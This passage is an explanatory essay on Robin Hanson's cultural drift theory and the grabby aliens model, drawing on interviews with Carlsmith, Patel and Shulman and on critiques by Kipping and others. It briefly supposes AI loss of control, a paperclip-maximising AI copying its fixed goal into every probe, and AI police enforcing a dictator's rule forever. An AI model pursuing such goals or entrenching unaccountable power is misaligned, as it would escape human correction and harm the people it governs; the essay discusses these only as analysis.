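Patel suggested that an AI trained on everything humans have written is an intellectual descendant, unlike the "paperclipper", the standard example of an AI that turns the world into something worthless. This is close to Hanson's claim that AIs inherit our culture. Carlsmith wasn't persuaded, because paperclips are a human concept too. He would care more about whether the AI was conscious or could feel pleasure. Patel said alignment still made him uneasy, since part of it sounded like a plan to "enslave a god". Carlsmith thought there must be better options than enslaving an AI or losing control of it.

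### From value change to cultural drift

After 2023 Hanson became much more worried about cultural change, for reasons that had little to do with AI. He came to the subject through falling birth rates. Standard growth models imply that innovation slows to a stop if population declines. When he looked for the causes of falling birth rates, he found about half a dozen cultural trends that all lowered fertility, and he wanted to know why so many would go wrong in the same direction.

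His answer was cultural drift, in which cultures change in harmful directions because selection no longer corrects them. The podcaster Jim Rutt discussed it with him in *Transcript of EP 235* after reading his essay "Beware Cultural Drift". *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, an outline of his 2024 Manifest talk, quotes him as saying there would be "hell to pay".

Hanson explained the mechanism at length in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, an interview with Ivan that probably dates from late 2025 or 2026, since Ivan transcribed it with Gemini 3.0. Some practices can vary from person to person, so people can try alternatives and copy what works. Others have to be the same across a whole culture, usually because law or morality forbids exceptions. Hanson's example is organ donation, by which he evidently means paid donation, since he says only Iran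 allows it. Practices like these can improve only if cultures differ and those with better practices grow while others shrink.

Hanson pictures cultures as a cloud of points that has to stay inside a moving region where survival is possible. Whether it can stay there depends on four conditions, all of which he thinks have worsened since 1700. Some of the details about present-day conditions come from a paragraph of his that *Considerations on Cultural Drift* reproduces.

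| Condition | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of change in the environment | World economy doubles in about 1,000 years | It doubles in under 20 years |
| Change within each culture | Slow, because people try to live as their parents did | Fast, because people admire activists who change the culture |
| Number of cultures | Hundreds of thousands, mostly peasant communities | A few hundred nations, with one elite culture across most of them |
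| Strength of selection | War, famine and disease destroy weaker cultures | Cultures hardly ever die |

Ivan objected that cultures have no clear borders. A firm's finance department, for example, may learn more from finance departments elsewhere than from the firm's own engineers. Hanson agreed that the right scale depends on the practice, and said he was most concerned about rules that apply almost everywhere. He also argued that selection between species has mattered more than selection within them, but when Ivan asked how much more, he could only say that the difference was substantial. Falling birth rates are easy to measure, but it is much harder to show that modern culture as a whole is maladaptive, because a practice may take centuries to fail.

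The theory is easy to confuse with Hanson's 2023 argument, partly because he already used the word "drift" then for ordinary changes in values. He argued that values had always changed and would soon change faster, and he mostly defended that change against people who wanted to stop it. In Lantz's paraphrase, his most confident prediction was that our descendants would be adapted to their circumstances. He now thinks our own culture is failing to adapt. The two views are compatible, because the cultures that fail will leave few descendants. But he no longer treats rapid cultural change as something to put up with for the sake of growth.

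His recent forecasts are correspondingly darker. Daniel Faggella's interview show, The Trajectory, sums up his position as a warning that the current world order will probably collapse and that a more adaptive one will replace it. In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson compares such a successor's rise to how Christians took over the Roman Empire by repeatedly doubling their numbers over three centuries. He expects the winners to become rich and peaceful too, form new monocultures and start drifting. Stopping this drift would require either much stronger selection among cultures or an even bigger change to the whole system, and he thinks both would be very hard.

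Hanson now uses survival as a standard for calling some changes in values bad. He had no such standard when he and Grace talked about songs and genres. He writes that "maladaptive lineages go away", so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs those descendants to exist. That is true, but it doesn't answer Carlsmith, because a lineage can survive for a very long time and do nothing its ancestors would have wanted.

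## What the grabby aliens model adds

Hanson expects some surviving lineages to become "grabby" and spread through space until they meet others doing the same. The idea came from a puzzle about timing, and the case for it depends little on worries about AI.

Humans seem to have appeared puzzlingly early. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) points out that about 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them roughly two thousand times as long. If life can evolve around those stars too, most of its chances to do so lie far in the future.

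### Hard steps and the deadline

Humans look even earlier if life must get through a series of unlikely "hard steps" to reach an advanced civilisation. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed this idea in 1983. Suggested steps include the origin of life and the origin of complex cells. Each step would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable, so almost no planet would produce an advanced civilisation.

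The chance of completing one hard step by time t is roughly proportional to t. For n steps in a row, it is proportional to t^n, as long as the overall chance stays small. With six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 2^6, or 64. Earth will have about five billion habitable years in total, but Hanson told Bankless that the average planet has about five trillion. That is a thousand times as long, which makes completing six steps 10^18 times more likely.

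The paper's own calculation is more careful because it allows for different star formation dates and planet lifetimes. If planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, today falls in the first 1% of arrival dates under nearly all the assumptions tested. With six steps and a limit of ten billion years, today still falls in roughly the first 11%.

Their explanation is that new civilisations can appear only before a deadline. Grabby civilisations expand fast and visibly, and they stop others from arising in the space they occupy. Once they have filled the universe, no new civilisation can appear, because the long-lived planets that remain will already be taken. Anyone who sees only natural stars must therefore have arrived before the deadline, so our early date is no longer surprising.

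When the Bankless hosts compared civilisations to cancer, Hanson told them that the likeness lies mainly in how civilisations begin. A cell typically needs about six unlikely mutations to become cancerous, so the risk climbs steeply with age. Almost no cell acquires them all, but a body has so many cells that about 40% of people develop cancer.

### The three parameters

The model has three unknowns, and the authors estimate each from a different observation.

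| Parameter | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Power n: how steeply the chance of a grabby civilisation rises with time | Timing of events in Earth's history | About 6, plausibly 3 to 12 |
| Birth rate: how often grabby civilisations start | Humanity's date, treated as a typical starting date | Known to within about a factor of two |
| Speed of expansion | No alien-controlled regions visible in the sky | More than half the speed of light |

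The estimate of n is based on the timing of hard steps. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, each step takes about the same share of the habitable period on average, and so does the time left over at the end. Earth has about 1.1 billion years left out of 5.4 billion, and dividing 5.4 by n + 1 gives 1.1 if n is about 3.9. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which gives an n of 12.5 instead. These values differ by a factor of three, so they are a shaky basis for an estimate. Hanson and colleagues chose six as a cautious middle value, though they also report results across the whole range.

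The estimate of the birth rate depends on a stranger argument, since humans aren't grabby and may never be. Hanson and his coauthors assume that we have some chance of becoming grabby within about ten million years, and that our place and time are typical of where and when this happens. The date of our appearance is then evidence about the birth rate even if we never become grabby. They compare this to estimating a planet's gravity from how high you feel you could jump, without jumping.

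The estimate of how fast grabby civilisations spread is based on the fact that we don't see any. If they spread slowly, we should see regions they control, which would usually look much larger in the sky than the full moon. If they spread at nearly the speed of light, they arrive soon after their light does. Any civilisation close enough for us to see would then usually have reached us already, and we wouldn't be here to look.

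Together, the estimates imply that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the volume of the universe, and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expand too, they could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. On Bankless, Hanson rounded these figures to one civilisation per million galaxies and a meeting in about a billion years.

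### Restraint or expansion

Hanson connected all this to AI when the Bankless hosts asked about an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He opposed a pause and said he feared that humanity might keep blocking new technology in the future. He argued that elites around the world already talk mainly to one another and settle on similar rules, even without a world government, and gave the response to COVID as an example. In his view, people like this arrangement because it seems to solve shared problems and prevent wars, so it could last for thousands of years.

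Someday somebody will be able to send a colony to another star, and the colonists would be beyond anyone's control. Their descendants could become very different and eventually come back to challenge the people who stayed behind. A civilisation that wanted to go on deciding everything together would therefore have to keep everyone at home. Hanson thinks this is how a civilisation becomes "quiet", spending its history in one place and having little effect beyond it.

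Hanson would let our descendants change freely, but he wanted to be honest about the downside he was asking people to accept, which he called "alienation". In his view, these descendants may push one another aside or fight wars, and they will take apart much of the natural universe, sometimes wastefully. He expects them to be almost entirely artificial within a thousand years.

Very little of this comes from the model. The grabby aliens paper derives where and when grabby civilisations should appear, given that some exist and keep expanding. It leaves open whether other civilisations stay quiet because they die out, lack the ability to expand or choose not to. The paper defends the assumption of expansion on the grounds that species and cultures have usually moved into empty territory when they could. Expansion takes only a few willing colonists, whatever the rest prefer. But the paper calls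 these tendencies "hardly iron laws", and the step from regulating AI to staying at home for ever is Hanson's own social theory.

We also can't use the model to work out how often restraint wins. Suppose there are R quiet civilisations for every one that becomes grabby. With n at six, R would have to be over 10,000 for us to expect even one other civilisation ever to have existed in our galaxy. For us to expect one to be active there now, R would have to be over ten million, even if quiet civilisations last a million years. In a Twitter poll by one of the model's co-authors, the median answer for humanity was about 2.5, or a 40% chance of becoming grabby. A silent galaxy is equally consistent with that answer and with odds of one in a thousand.

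The model also gives no reason to hurry. A pause of 10,000 years would be 1/20,000 of the shortest estimated time until we meet aliens, which is 200 million years. Only restraint that lasts more or less for ever makes a civilisation quiet, so Hanson's case against a pause depends on his claim that such controls tend to become permanent.

When one of the hosts suggested that a civilisation has to grab or be grabbed, Hanson pointed out that people don't have to steal just because others might, since they can make laws against theft. He thinks nobody enforces such laws in the space around us, so whatever we leave will probably go to someone else. But he also expected grabby civilisations to treasure the few quiet ones they found as evidence of what other aliens might be like, though he admitted that this might involve freeze-drying us.

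### Does expansion mean losing control?

The distances involved support Hanson here. By the paper's count of galaxies, a region containing a million of them would have a radius of about 500 million light years. Nobody could govern it from a capital at the centre, because an order would take about 500 million years to reach the edge.

But colonists could leave with values they were unable or unwilling to change. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips, and which copied that goal exactly into every probe it launched, would be grabby without its descendants becoming alien to it. A civilization could therefore limit change without limiting expansion, though Hanson treats the two as almost the same choice.

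Patel raised the same issue in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, his June 2023 interview, when he asked whether a civilisation would keep changing once it had discovered every technology. Shulman thought growth that doubled every few months would soon reach physical limits, and change would then become very slow. He also thought a society could get stuck. For example, if one election in fifty produced a dictator who could program AI police to enforce his rule for ever, democracy wouldn't last a billion years. On this view, a civilisation might settle its values, well or badly, before most of its colonists had left.

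Shulman also disagreed with Hanson about how much competition must determine outcomes. He agreed that if even one AI or institution wanted to copy itself without limit, it could quickly use up its own resources. But he thought shared norms or secure property rights could stop it from taking everyone else's. People could also require anyone who created a new mind to provide for it. Such rules would be easier to set up before expansion than after, which is a reason to take some care over how expansion begins rather than simply permit or forbid it.

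Patel's question about war in space bears on whether a quiet civilisation could survive. Shulman said that distance might favour the defender, because attackers can bring little and at high speed even a grain of dust can destroy a ship. But an attacker could use a thousand years of a star's output to conquer another star and then benefit from it for a billion years. He didn't claim to know which side would have the advantage.

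### Objections to the model

The main scientific objection is that there may be no hard steps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, argue that humans may have appeared when they did because Earth was unsuitable for them and some of their ancestors until late in its history. The timing of complex life would then have depended on when conditions became suitable, not on an unlikely accident. They accept that the five most popular candidates for hard steps are fairly evenly spaced, as Carter's model predicts, and they don't claim to have disproved the model. But if they are right, the steep power law has no basis, and our early date needs little explanation.

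The astronomer David Kipping made a similar objection in a video, and Hanson answered him in a 2024 blog post, *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*. Hanson replied that if intelligence is more or less inevitable on planets like ours, there should be a huge number of civilisations among the 10²⁴ stars we can observe. He argued that almost none of them can have become visible, which would be very bad news for our own prospects. This is a fair reply to Kipping, who thinks expansion "just doesn't happen for some reason", but it isn't evidence that the hard steps are real.

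Kipping also suggested that small, dim stars can't support creatures like us, which would rule out most of the long-lived planets that make us look early. Hanson agreed that such planets face more obstacles, but thought ocean-covered worlds would avoid many of them. If all the long-lived planets are barren, the paper's figures put humans in roughly the first tenth of arrivals, which is a little unusual but hardly requires a universe full of aliens to explain it.

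A third complaint is that very fast aliens are a convenient excuse for not seeing any. The astronomer Avi Loeb added that such speeds need unrealistic amounts of energy and shielding. Hanson answered that he had inferred the speed from data, and that promising designs already exist for travel at 15% of the speed of light. But the inference works only if grabby aliens exist, and the sky would also look empty if there were none. The designs he mentioned are also much too slow for his model, which fits the evidence badly at speeds below about a third of the speed of light.

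The speed estimate also requires alien territory to look different from a distance. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions this, arguing that machines might expand inconspicuously. Hanson and his co-authors had already written that if the changes are subtle, aliens could be expanding more slowly, and astronomers might find the borders of their territory as long circular arcs in the sky. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024), by Kipping and Geraint Lewis, also suggests checking the hypothesis by searching distant galaxies. So observation could support the theory, but ruling it out would be hard.

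Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, uses a simpler model with no hard steps to ask how rare self-spreading technology must be for the universe not to be full of it already. If the technology spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, starting 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, one launch per million galaxies is enough to fill half the universe by now. At close to the speed of light, one per billion galaxies is enough.

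One important part of Hanson's picture therefore doesn't depend on the dispute about evolution, because a tiny number of expanding civilisations could take over most of space. This doesn't show that any have. As Kipping notes, observers like us would find themselves in an untouched region whether the universe was almost empty or almost full. To choose between the two, he has to decide how much weight to give a theory for predicting more observers, which philosophers still disagree about. One common rule favours a universe about 63% full, close to Hanson's figure, but Kipping offers this only as a rough guide.
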